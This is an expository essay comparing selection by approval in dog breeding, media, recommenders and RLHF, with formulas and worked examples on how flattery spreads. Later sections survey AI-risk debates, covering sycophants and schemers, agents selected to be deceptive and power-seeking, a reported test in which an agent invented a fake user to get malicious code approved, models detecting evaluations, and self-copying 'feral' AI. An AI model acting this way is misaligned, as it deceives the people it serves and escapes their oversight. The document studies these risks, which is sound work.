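# What human approval selects for besides helpfulness: evidence from domestic animals, media, recommender systems and AI

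## How selection by approval works and how side traits arise

Selection by approval happens when people's favourable responses determine which members of a varied set persist and multiply. For example, a dog breeder chooses the parents of the next litter, a listener replays one song and skips another, and a rater marks one of two chatbot answers as better. The selector is the person or group whose approval decides the outcome. The approval signal is the recorded response that determines what is selected, such as the breeder's choice or the rater's mark. Selectors usually have some quality in mind, such as gentleness in a dog or helpfulness in a chatbot, but selection favours whatever tends to accompany a high signal. A side trait is a trait that becomes more common under selection even though it is not the quality the selector wanted.

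In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin distinguished two ways in which people change animal breeds, in a passage quoted in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*. In methodical selection, a breeder works towards a preconceived idea of the breed. In unconscious selection, an owner keeps "the individuals which he prizes most" and changes the breed without meaning to. Some biologists use "unconscious selection" more broadly. In *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals*, Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019) apply it to traits that evolve unintentionally because animals breed in an unnatural environment. Calm animals may breed more successfully in cages, for example, even if nobody prefers them. Such cases don't count as selection by approval, which requires that animals be selected because someone likes them.

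| Case | What varies | Who selects | Approval signal | What passes to the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tameness breeding | Animals' reactions to people | Experimenters | Score on a standard test of fear and aggression | Genes of the tamest animals |
| Pet breeding | Looks, health and temperament | Breeders and buyers | Choice of parents, purchases | Genes of the chosen parents |
| Media | Stories, songs, headlines | Audiences, and editors who watch them | Listening, buying, retelling, clicking | Copies and imitations, which people alter as they remake them |
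| Recommender systems | Posts and videos | Users, by way of a ranking algorithm | Engagement: clicks, viewing time, shares, replies | The system's predictions, and the styles that creators repeat |
| Preference training | The answers an AI model might give | Raters, or models standing in for them | A preference between two answers | The model's adjusted parameters |

The rows differ most in the last column. Offspring inherit only part of what made their parents attractive. Singers and storytellers change what they pass on, often in a consistent direction. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* describes the DarwinTunes experiment, which removed the human makers. A computer mutated and recombined short melodic loops, listeners' preferences decided which loops reproduced, and the loops drifted towards the harmonies and rhythms of Western pop. Preference training selects among the answers a single model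 could give, rather than among a population of animals or tunes, and makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

### How preference training works

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. It starts from a base model, a network that has learned only to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model generated George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers first fine-tune a base model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies and then stops.

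Next they collect comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. A comparison gives a direction and no grade, so developers need a way to turn many directions into a score. The usual tool is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

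where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of two points gives it 88%.

The scores come from a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs the score r. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes fitting it by maximising the average logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the raters' actual choices. This means looking for the scores that make those choices most likely.

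Then the language model changes. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and unlimited pursuit of its score goes wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. The ideal solution to this trade-off has a simple form:

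new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/τ)

A small τ means a weak penalty and strong optimisation. Suppose raters compare equally good answers and pick the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices gives the longer answer a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the starting model wrote long and short answers equally often, optimisation at τ = 1 makes 60% of its answers long. At τ = 0.25 the share rises to about 84%, even though the raters' mild preference for long answers hasn't changed.

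*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) also analyses best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The developer draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. This is the closest parallel to breeding, since the developer generates an actual batch of candidates and keeps only the top one.

Training methods have changed since the original recipe. Lambert describes direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model, and the use of feedback from AI models in place of human raters. Preference training is now one of several stages, and much of the newest work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a unit test or a check on a mathematical answer, so being likeable doesn't raise an answer's score.

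### Four routes to a side trait

The simplest way for a side trait to spread is through direct reward. Selectors respond to the trait itself, knowingly or not, as when raters lean towards long answers. The trait need not be connected to the quality the selectors wanted.

A correlated response is a change in a trait that selectors ignore, caused by its connection to a trait they select for. In animals the connection is genetic. Walsh's lecture notes *Selection on Multiple Traits* (2023) give two sources for it: pleiotropy, where one gene affects both traits, and linkage disequilibrium, where variants of different genes occur together more often than chance would produce. Linkage disequilibrium decays over time as recombination separates the variants. Gering and colleagues cite the bulldog as a case of pleiotropy. Breeders wanted a short, stout dog, and that build leaves bulldogs virtually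 unable to mate without help. Broiler chickens, bred for rapid growth, suffer skeletal, metabolic and circulatory disorders, and up to 20% of a flock may die. Harmful variants can also hitch-hike, becoming more common because they are close to a favoured variant on the same chromosome. According to *Deleterious alleles in the context of domestication, inbreeding, and selection*, this happens when their combined harm is smaller than the favoured variant's advantage. The most famous candidate for a correlated response is the fox experiment, in which researchers selected only for tameness and reported changes in body and coat as well, though *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a different cause for such changes.

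Under relaxed selection, a quality may decay because the pressure that once maintained it is gone. This can happen even if the selector does not respond to the quality and it is not linked to anything the selector rewards. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* distinguishes this from reversed selection, in which a behaviour has become harmful and tends to disappear. Under relaxed selection the behaviour has merely stopped being useful, and it may last for many generations as neutral mutations erode it. Preference training differs from breeding because its ideal solution contains no equivalent of mutation, so a quality that is statistically independent of the reward keeps exactly the frequency it had in the starting model. If it declines in practice, the cause must be a trade-off with something raters reward, or the imperfections of real training.

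In a founder effect, a trait is common because the starting population happened to carry it. Over the past 200 to 300 years, dog breeders closed their breeds to outside animals. *The genetic consequences of dog breed formation* reports that the resulting population bottlenecks made individual disease mutations more common by chance. A few common variants with large effects now probably account for the high risk of certain diseases in particular breeds. For a language model, the equivalent of the starting population is the old probability in the formula for the ideal solution. A mannerism from the original training text persists unless the reward counts against it, and an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

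Side traits can arise by several routes in the same population, and biologists often cannot tell these routes apart. *A selective sweep of >8 Mb on chromosome 26*, a study of the Boxer genome, lists random fixation, linkage and pleiotropy as possible origins of health problems in modern breeds. *Population Genomics Reveals Elevated Inbreeding and Accumulation of Deleterious Mutations*, a study of white raccoon dogs, lists small founding populations, hitch-hiking and relaxed selection as separate contributors to the harmful mutations in domestic animals.

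### Three formulas

Breeders have long had a rule for how far a trait will move. The breeder's equation, which Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, attributes to Jay Lush, is

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from additive genetic differences, which parents pass on reliably. If breeders keep every animal above some threshold, then S = iσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the trait and i is the selection intensity. For a normally distributed trait, i depends only on the fraction they keep: 0.798 for the top half, 1.755 for the top tenth, 2.665 for the top hundredth. Keeping the top hundredth instead of the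 top tenth therefore raises the intensity by only about half.

The gain is proportional to heritability. If heritability is 0.25 and the top 5% become parents, the average rises by about half a standard deviation per generation. If heritability is near zero, even the strictest choice of parents barely changes the average.

For a trait that breeders ignore, Walsh gives

CRy = i · hx · hy · rA · σy

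Here x is the trait under selection and y is the ignored one. CRy is the change in the average of y in the next generation, i is the selection intensity on x, hx and hy are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σy is the standard deviation of y. rA is the correlation between the animals' breeding values for the two traits, where a breeding value is the part of a trait that an animal passes on. Walsh warns against predicting the change in y by multiplying the parents' advantage in y by its heritability, because the parents may owe that advantage to a shared environment, which their offspring do not inherit. For example, suppose the chosen parents are 10 units above average in x and 5 units above average in y, and y has a heritability of 0.3. Multiplying 5 by 0.3 gives a predicted gain of 1.5 in y, but the true change may be positive, negative or zero.

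The most general of the formulas is the work of George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory. In the version of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The units can be animals, songs or answers. Each unit has a trait value z, z̄ is the average of z over all units, and Δz̄ is the change in that average. Relative fitness, w, is a unit's share of the next set divided by its share of the present one, so w averages one. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which is positive when units with more of the trait leave more descendants. Δz is the difference in trait value between a unit and its descendants, and E is the average over units. Gardner calls the covariance the selection term and the remainder the transmission term.

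Direct reward and correlated response both contribute to the covariance term, which does not distinguish them. Decay under relaxed selection appears in the transmission term, because descendants are slightly worse than their parents and no covariance offsets the loss. A founder effect is already present in the starting mean, z̄.

Van Veelen and colleagues have objected that the Price equation is true but empty, like a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts that it is a mathematical identity but defends it as a rearrangement that reveals hidden relations. Gardner replies that it defines selection and was never meant to predict what a particular population will do. The equation also applies outside biology. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic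 learning*, uses it to derive a common form for natural selection and stochastic gradient descent, a standard method of training neural networks, and Shapira and colleagues prove a covariance rule for language models. The same equation can therefore describe foxes and chatbots, but it gives no reason to expect a trait found in foxes to appear in chatbots, because the covariances have to be measured in each case.

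### A worked example

Suppose raters score chatbot answers, and that

approval = helpfulness + ½ × flattery + noise

The three ingredients are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of one. Noise stands for the rater's mood, haste and everything else. The variance of approval is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, so its standard deviation is 1.5. The selector keeps the top tenth of answers, an intensity of 1.755. Among the answers that survive, each ingredient rises by

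i × Cov(ingredient, approval) / (standard deviation of approval)

The covariance of helpfulness with approval is 1, so helpfulness rises by 1.755 × 1/1.5 = 1.17 standard deviations. Flattery has a covariance of 0.5 with approval, so it rises by 0.59. Noise also rises by 1.17, so luck contributes as much as helpfulness to the surviving answers' high scores. Price's covariance gives the same figures. A surviving answer has w = 10 and a discarded one has w = 0, which makes the covariance of w with flattery 0.59.

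Flattery can also rise when raters ignore it, if it is correlated with helpfulness. Suppose approval is now helpfulness plus noise, and flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with helpfulness, perhaps because attentive answers tend to contain both useful detail and compliments. The standard deviation of approval is then √2, or about 1.41. Helpfulness rises by 1.24, and flattery rises by 1.755 × 0.3/1.41 = 0.37. With a correlation of about 0.47, flattery would rise by 0.59, as much as it did when raters rewarded it.

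These numbers would be smaller in animals. If helpfulness and flattery were independent traits of a dog, each with a heritability of 0.25, the first set-up would raise them by 0.29 and 0.15 in the next generation. Best-of-N sampling has no such reduction, because the user receives the selected answer itself. Choosing the best of ten answers has a selection intensity of 1.54, slightly weaker than selecting the top tenth of all possible answers, because the best of ten random draws is not always in that top tenth.

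The rise in flattery alone does not show which set-up produced it. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, makes the same point with simulated songs. In three simulations, each generation of 1,000 singers learned from the one before, and the songs grew steadily simpler over 20 generations. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they picked teachers at random and simplified what they misremembered. In the third, they preferred teachers with complex songs, but forgetting removed more complexity than the preference added. The decline looks almost identical in all three. Walsh gives a crop example in which protein content rose among the selected plants although direct selection was acting to lower it.

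The outcome alone doesn't show whether a trait was selected directly or came along with another trait that was. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* explains how biologists split a trait's response into a direct and an indirect part, using the genetic covariances among the traits and the strength of selection on each. A simpler test for human raters is to have them choose between answers that are equally helpful and differ only in flattery. They will pick the flattering answer more than half the time if they reward flattery directly, and half the time if flattery is only correlated with helpfulness.

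The remedy for a side trait depends on how it arose. Where raters reward flattery, the selector can instruct them differently or subtract flattery's weight from the score. In the example, flattery then stops rising and the gain in helpfulness improves from 1.17 to 1.24, because selection no longer acts partly on flattery. Where raters already ignore flattery and it rises only because it is correlated with helpfulness, the same instruction does nothing. The selector then has to penalise flattery by 0.3 points per unit to hold it level, and helpfulness rises by 1.16 instead of 1.24. Removing a correlated side trait therefore reduces the gain in helpfulness, unless the selector can weaken the correlation by finding candidates that are helpful without flattering. If a quality decays under relaxed selection, the selector has to make it part of the approval signal. A founder effect may require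 new stock, because if every candidate carries the trait to the same degree, its covariance with approval is zero, however much the selector dislikes it.

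## Three views of what selection for approval produces

A selector can use the formulas to calculate the size of a side trait after someone has measured how the trait varies with approval, but not to predict which side traits will appear. Writers on AI disagree about which ones to expect. Some expect selection for approval to produce cooperative systems, much as it produced friendly dogs. Others expect it to produce whatever wins approval, which in a capable system may include misleading the judge. Still others think that animals are a poor guide to AI and that both camps rely on them too heavily.

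### Approval breeds cooperation

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, gives the most developed version of the hopeful view. It replies to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection would make advanced AI selfish and eager to dominate. Hendrycks started from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Natural selection takes place wherever all three hold, in software as much as in bacteria. They seem to hold for AI, because many systems exist, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the successful ones.

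Boudry and Friederich accept this but argue that little follows from it, because Lewontin's conditions are a minimum that populations can meet to very different degrees. They take the idea of a "Darwinian space" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Every population has a position in this space along several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals are copied, whether small changes in design make small differences to success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Textbook cases of evolution lie close together. Empires and most computer viruses lie far from them, because empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses reproduce at different rates but don't mutate.

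AI also differs from the textbook cases. Engineers make large redesigns, whereas natural selection mostly works through small variations. Companies borrow from their rivals, so features spread between lineages as well as from parent to offspring. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people with some foresight choose which variations to try and, above all, which to keep. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them as well as natural selection in the wild does. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses this broad definition to establish that natural selection acts on AI, then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses.

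Dogs are Boudry and Friederich's main example. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or stop those dogs from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. All of Lewontin's conditions hold, yet these dogs are close to the opposite of selfish. Fighting dogs also fit the argument, because their breeders wanted aggression. Boudry and Friederich write that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". They use "domesticated" to mean only that humans control reproduction, and they warn that it doesn't mean safe, since an AI weapon that an army selected for lethality would be domesticated. Today's AI counts as domesticated because companies decide which models to build, release and retire.

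Taken strictly, the argument is that selectors get what they select for. It leads to cooperative AI only if selectors also want cooperation and can recognise it. Boudry's own description of current systems shows how selection can also produce a trait nobody asked for. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that companies, regulators and customers press for obedient and helpful AI, to the point where the systems become "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". He doesn't regard this flattery as a step towards domination.

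One objection is that competition will force companies to cut corners, whatever they would prefer. Boudry and Friederich answer with aviation and nuclear power, which became safer over decades of commercial and national rivalry. Airlines competed on their safety records, and security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because its uses are varied and its workings opaque. A difference that matters more for selection by approval is that passengers and regulators can't miss a plane crash, but a user may never discover that a pleasing answer was wrong. Aviation is therefore good evidence that competition can favour safety when customers see the failures, but only weak evidence that it will do so when the failures please them.

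A second objection is that an AI that understood how people were selecting it might deceive them by behaving meekly until selection was over. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it sets out to explain. For evolution to produce that selfishness, each generation of AI would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the change. Their reply, if right, rules out only the evolutionary route to dangerous AI. They leave aside deception that arises in other ways and instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

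Boudry and Friederich also concede that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, the systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. Blind selection would then take over, and they agree with Hendrycks that the result could be a grave danger to human societies.

Defenders of the breeding comparison also use it against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training cannot reliably instil the goal it rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. The defenders answer that AI developers choose the training texts, tasks and rewards, as breeders choose the kennel and the mate, whereas nobody designed the environment in which humans evolved. They say dogs should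 be judged by how well they behave around people, which is what breeders selected for, and not by how well they maximise their offspring in any conceivable setting. By that standard, they argue, most dogs turned out well. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and the sight of a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding.

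Even so, a good dog may be a poor model for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A dog's devotion suits an animal that depends on its owner. A superintelligence with the same attachments might prefer ideal owners to the ones it has, and alter or replace humanity to get them. It might also fill the world with contented, brilliant dogs. The defenders answer that anyone breeding dogs for intelligence would proceed in stages and could improve the dogs' values along the way, but this is reassuring only if the breeders can tell at each stage what needs improving.

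### Approval breeds whatever wins approval

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) presents the contrary view as a story about hiring, which *High-level hopes for AI alignment* retells. A rich eight-year-old must hire an adult to run a company, manage a fortune and make the decisions a parent would make. The child can set a work trial or an interview but sees no CVs or references. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Some are sycophants, who want to please the child in the short run even at the child's long-term expense. Others are schemers, who want the money and power for themselves. All of them have reason to do well in the trial.

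If saints and schemers earn the same reward r, the formula for the ideal result of preference training multiplies the initial share of each by the same factor, exp(r/τ). The child's approval therefore leaves the ratio of saints to schemers unchanged.

Sycophants can gain a large advantage over saints when optimisation is strong, even if the child rarely misjudges an answer. Suppose that on one question in twenty the right answer annoys the child, so a saint who gives it loses one point of reward and a sycophant who gives the welcome answer does not. Sycophants then average 0.05 points more. The ratio of sycophants to saints grows by a factor of about 2.7 at τ = 0.05 and about 148 at τ = 0.01, where optimisation is stronger. Schemers who copy the sycophants gain just as much.

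Cotra's types are defined by their motives, which are hard to infer from behaviour. Models trained on human preferences do flatter their users, but a model can do this because training reinforced flattering answers, without wanting praise or anything else. Flattery is therefore evidence that the reward favours flattery, but it doesn't show which of Cotra's types the model is.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks moved the problem from a single hiring decision to a whole population of AI agents. He argued that companies and governments will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and will hand over more and more decisions to them. He predicted that these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". In an appendix table, he distinguished this from the older fear that faulty training would produce one dangerous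 optimiser in a leading laboratory. He likened AI agents to living things, many of them acting at once, and noted that an agent which pursued its objective to extremes might lose fitness. Aligning one AI with one person wouldn't be enough if less scrupulous agents outcompeted it. In this account, selection depends largely on the approval of organisations that want to win, so a trait can spread even if most of the people it affects would reject it.

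Paul Christiano helped develop the preference-training method RLHF at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge and anyone who tries to stop them is as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

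Field summarises Christiano and his host Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as calling RLHF a temporary band-aid, because it gives an AI an incentive to score highly and doesn't teach it to help. Hinton added that a system which gives "answers that humans like" may still not be pursuing the goals people intended. Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to the software site GitHub. The agent needed a human maintainer's approval, so it invented another user to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable.

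The episode is strong evidence that a capable model will sometimes deceive a person to complete a task, but weaker evidence about preference training, since rewarding completed tasks could produce the same conduct without using human preferences. Christiano's percentages also depend on how fast AI improves. He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and someone who shared his view of training but expected slower progress would estimate a lower risk.

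Good behaviour in current models doesn't reassure him much. Patel's summary of his position is that better graders, and fixes for models that earn high scores in unintended ways, should help for the next few model generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly gives a positive view of current models but raises concerns about later ones, arguing that alignment would be easy if developers only had to train away misbehaviour they could readily detect.

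### The exchange over evolvable AI

The two views came into direct conflict in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). That April, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI*, about systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. In Tierra, an ecosystem-style experiment with digital organisms, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites.

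This is nearly the same distinction that Boudry and Friederich had drawn between domesticated and feral AI, and nobody in the exchange wants self-copying AI loose. They disagree about whether breeders can keep control. Boudry replied to the paper in an essay and then in a letter to PNAS, the three scientists answered in July, and Boudry responded again.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry first object that Boudry and Friederich imagine a central breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology," they write, in a passage that Boudry quotes. He replies that selection by many people is still breeding, and that thousands of people, often without meaning to, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. Dogs became so varied because breeders' tastes differed,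 and he thinks a similar variety of tastes makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

Boudry's reply is persuasive for traits on which people's tastes differ, but it fails for traits that most people like. If some owners like large dogs and others like small ones, their choices need not produce a general trend in size. But if nearly every user enjoys praise, adding more users does not weaken selection for flattery. Nor does it weaken selection for features that help a model spread whoever is choosing, such as being easy to copy.

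The three scientists and Boudry also disagree about what happens after release. The scientists argue that a company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement or for getting past content filters, and criminals may select for skill at attack. Boudry grants that this can happen but denies that it is blind evolution. He compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, so the harm came from human intentions. He also dismisses the question of who controlled whom when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. To him, saying that the plants manipulated their growers is like saying that poodle genes manipulate people who like fluffy dogs.

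Boudry is right about the wording here, but concedes the point that matters for selection by approval. People can reinforce a product that harms them, whether or not the process is called blind, and the firm making it may care only that they keep coming back. Cigarettes, for example, have a directly rewarded trait that many smokers would reject on reflection. This example doesn't support the idea that such products will go on to seek power.

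In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that as AI grows more complex, people will have to evaluate it "phenotypically", by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that they are probably right about evaluation, and that the same was true of all breeding until recently. Breeders knew nothing of genes and still produced gentle dogs. He and Friederich had already mentioned the risk of such failures in their joint paper, citing potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

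Testing a system's outward behavior can miss rare failures. If a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A system used a million times a day could then fail 300 times a day. A dog breeder's tests have the same limit, but one dog can bite only so many people, while every copy of a model shares the same flaw. The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use, which is already doubtful. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's remark that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants.

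The scientists' main argument is that developers select AI for cognitive capacity, and human control depends on humans having more of that capacity than AI does. Breeders selected animals and plants for traits such as coat colour, milk and the size of a corn stalk, none of which helps an organism escape. In a figure from the PNAS paper, reproduced in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, control over animals holds steady, while control over AI declines as benchmark scores rise.

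Boudry responds with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster, but they are no harder to switch off. He argues that ability doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that someone has to program that wish or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

Both sides' arguments have gaps. A chess program's ability covers only chess, so it tells us little about systems that can write software and persuade people. The three scientists show how capability would make escape easier, but not why a system would try to escape. Their account of animals is also too simple, since breeders selected many dogs for obedience, which bears directly on control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that breeding made domestic species more controllable. It adds that harmful manipulation doesn't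 require intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. That makes the danger broader, but it also weakens the idea that human control depends mainly on being cleverer.

The two sides partly address different questions about deception. The PNAS paper argued that models already deceive well enough to hide which of them are safe. Boudry attributes the appearance of deception to training on human writing: a model placed in a story about a rogue AI continues the story, just as it would declare its love in a romance. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and he notes that companies retrain models that misbehave. Müller and colleagues respond that deception gives a system leverage over people, whatever its origin. For someone choosing between systems, this is the stronger point, because a false answer misleads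 whether or not the system gains from it. Retraining does select against deception, but only when somebody catches it.

They also disagree about how near the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in which models broke into other machines and installed copies there. Boudry expects some self-copying AI to get loose eventually, by accident or malice. He foresees a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping hunt down the feral ones. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but too vague for regulators, who would need measurable signs that a system had become able to evolve.

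### Animal comparisons predict little

Everyone in this exchange reasons from other species, and sometimes from other machines. The examples include dogs, potatoes, sugar beet, bacteria, the rabies virus and chess computers, and they usually support the view of the person who raised them. A sceptic can reasonably object that such comparisons show what is possible but give little evidence of what is likely in a system that learns differently.

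Breeding and gradient descent differ most plainly in how they make changes. A breeder waits for useful variation to turn up, sees only the finished animal, and passes on whole sets of shuffled genes. Gradient descent changes a model's parameters directly. For each batch of training examples, it calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts them all slightly in the direction that improves it. It should therefore remove an unwanted habit far more efficiently than a breeder can remove, say, a dog's habit of attacking strangers. Preference training still relies partly on luck, as breeding does, because the model has to produce an answer before that answer can earn a reward, but the adjustment that follows is calculated.

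Precise adjustment doesn't by itself prevent side traits. Let x measure the behaviour that training rewards and y some other behaviour. Write g for the list of numbers showing how strongly a behaviour responds to each parameter. A small step of size η that increases x as steeply as possible changes the two behaviours by approximately

Δx = η (gx · gx) and Δy = η (gx · gy)

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a model with two parameters and gx = (3, 4). If gy = (4, 3), then x rises by 25η and y by 24η, almost as much, though nobody rewarded y. If gy = (4, −3), y doesn't move at all. Behaviours that depend on the same parameters in the same way therefore change together, and the product gx · gy does the job that the genetic correlation does in the breeder's formula. A neural network can have correlated responses, but its correlations come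 from its own parameters, so a geneticist's measurements on foxes or dogs reveal nothing about their size.

Models also have a different starting point from dogs, because a language model trained on human writing can give a good description of what people want in a companion, while a dog's genome contains no such description. Developers can try to tie the model's behaviour to that description. Being able to produce the description doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it, since the same model can also play a villain convincingly, but further training does seem to link the two to a large extent. Developers can train models to recognise when a distressed user holds a false belief and to question it gently. When models endorse the delusion instead, the reason is often that their developers also want people to enjoy talking to them. Training models more precisely toward that aim would make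 them endorse delusions more consistently.

Models inherit both good and bad traits from human text, a kind of founder effect. If Boudry is right that models deceive because they continue stories written by people, then deception, one of the best-known dangers of AI, has a cause that is absent in dogs and foxes. Models also generalise peculiarly. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can alter a model's conduct in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. People don't usually change so much in response to a few recent rewards.

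Some writers answer that a comparison is still useful and that natural selection is the right one. Hendrycks ignored the difference between natural and artificial selection because it makes little theoretical difference to whether Lewontin's conditions hold, a reason Boudry and Friederich report and accept. A further argument, from contraception, is that a process that selects on results can leave creatures with drives that produced those results only in the environment where the drives arose, and that persist when the environment changes. Breeders and developers can choose the environment, but this doesn't remove the problem, because they reward what they observe rather than installing motives directly. A model will also meet situations after release that its training never included.

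Breeding is the closer comparison in one respect, because a developer who sees a released model misbehave can retrain it, whereas nobody was there to redesign human desires when contraception appeared. Breeding is therefore the better guide to failures that people notice in time to correct, and natural selection is the better guide to those they don't notice until it is too late. Choosing between the two comparisons in advance means guessing how much the selectors will notice.

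Human learning is another candidate, since brains adjust their connections in response to experience, which is closer to gradient descent than reshuffling genes is. But people can't easily choose what their brains find rewarding, and cruelty or theft sometimes feels good. AI developers do choose what to reward, though in preference training they leave part of that choice to raters and users, whose tastes then affect what is rewarded.

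### The facts in dispute

One of the factual questions behind the disagreement is whether selecting for one trait brings others with it. Boudry and Friederich expect selectors to get obedience without a hidden drive to dominate, while Müller and colleagues expect capability to come with a loss of control. An experiment in animals or models can test for such a link by selecting for one trait and measuring the others, but a result in animals doesn't carry over to models, or vice versa.

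Selection can favour a trait without such a link if people reward the trait directly, so the result also depends on what selectors respond to. The hopeful view requires them to dislike deception and to recognise it. For flattery and other pleasing faults, much depends on how often momentary approval differs from considered judgement. In the hiring example at τ = 0.05, sycophants gained on saints by a factor of 2.7 when the child misjudged one question in twenty. Halving the child's errors reduces the factor to about 1.6, and sycophants would gain nothing if approval always matched considered judgement.

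In all these calculations, the selector's taste is fixed. But a chatbot that accustoms its users to praise, or a platform that accustoms them to outrage, could change what they approve of next. Selection would then strengthen a preference it had helped create. Whether this happens depends as much on how people respond as on what the AI does.

The last dispute is over whether unintended traits can be corrected. Boudry points to companies retraining models that misbehave, while Müller and colleagues point to failures that tests of outward behavior miss. To remove an unintended trait, a selector has to detect it, accept any resulting loss of usefulness, and still control the copies already in use.

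## Does breeding for tameness bring other traits with it?

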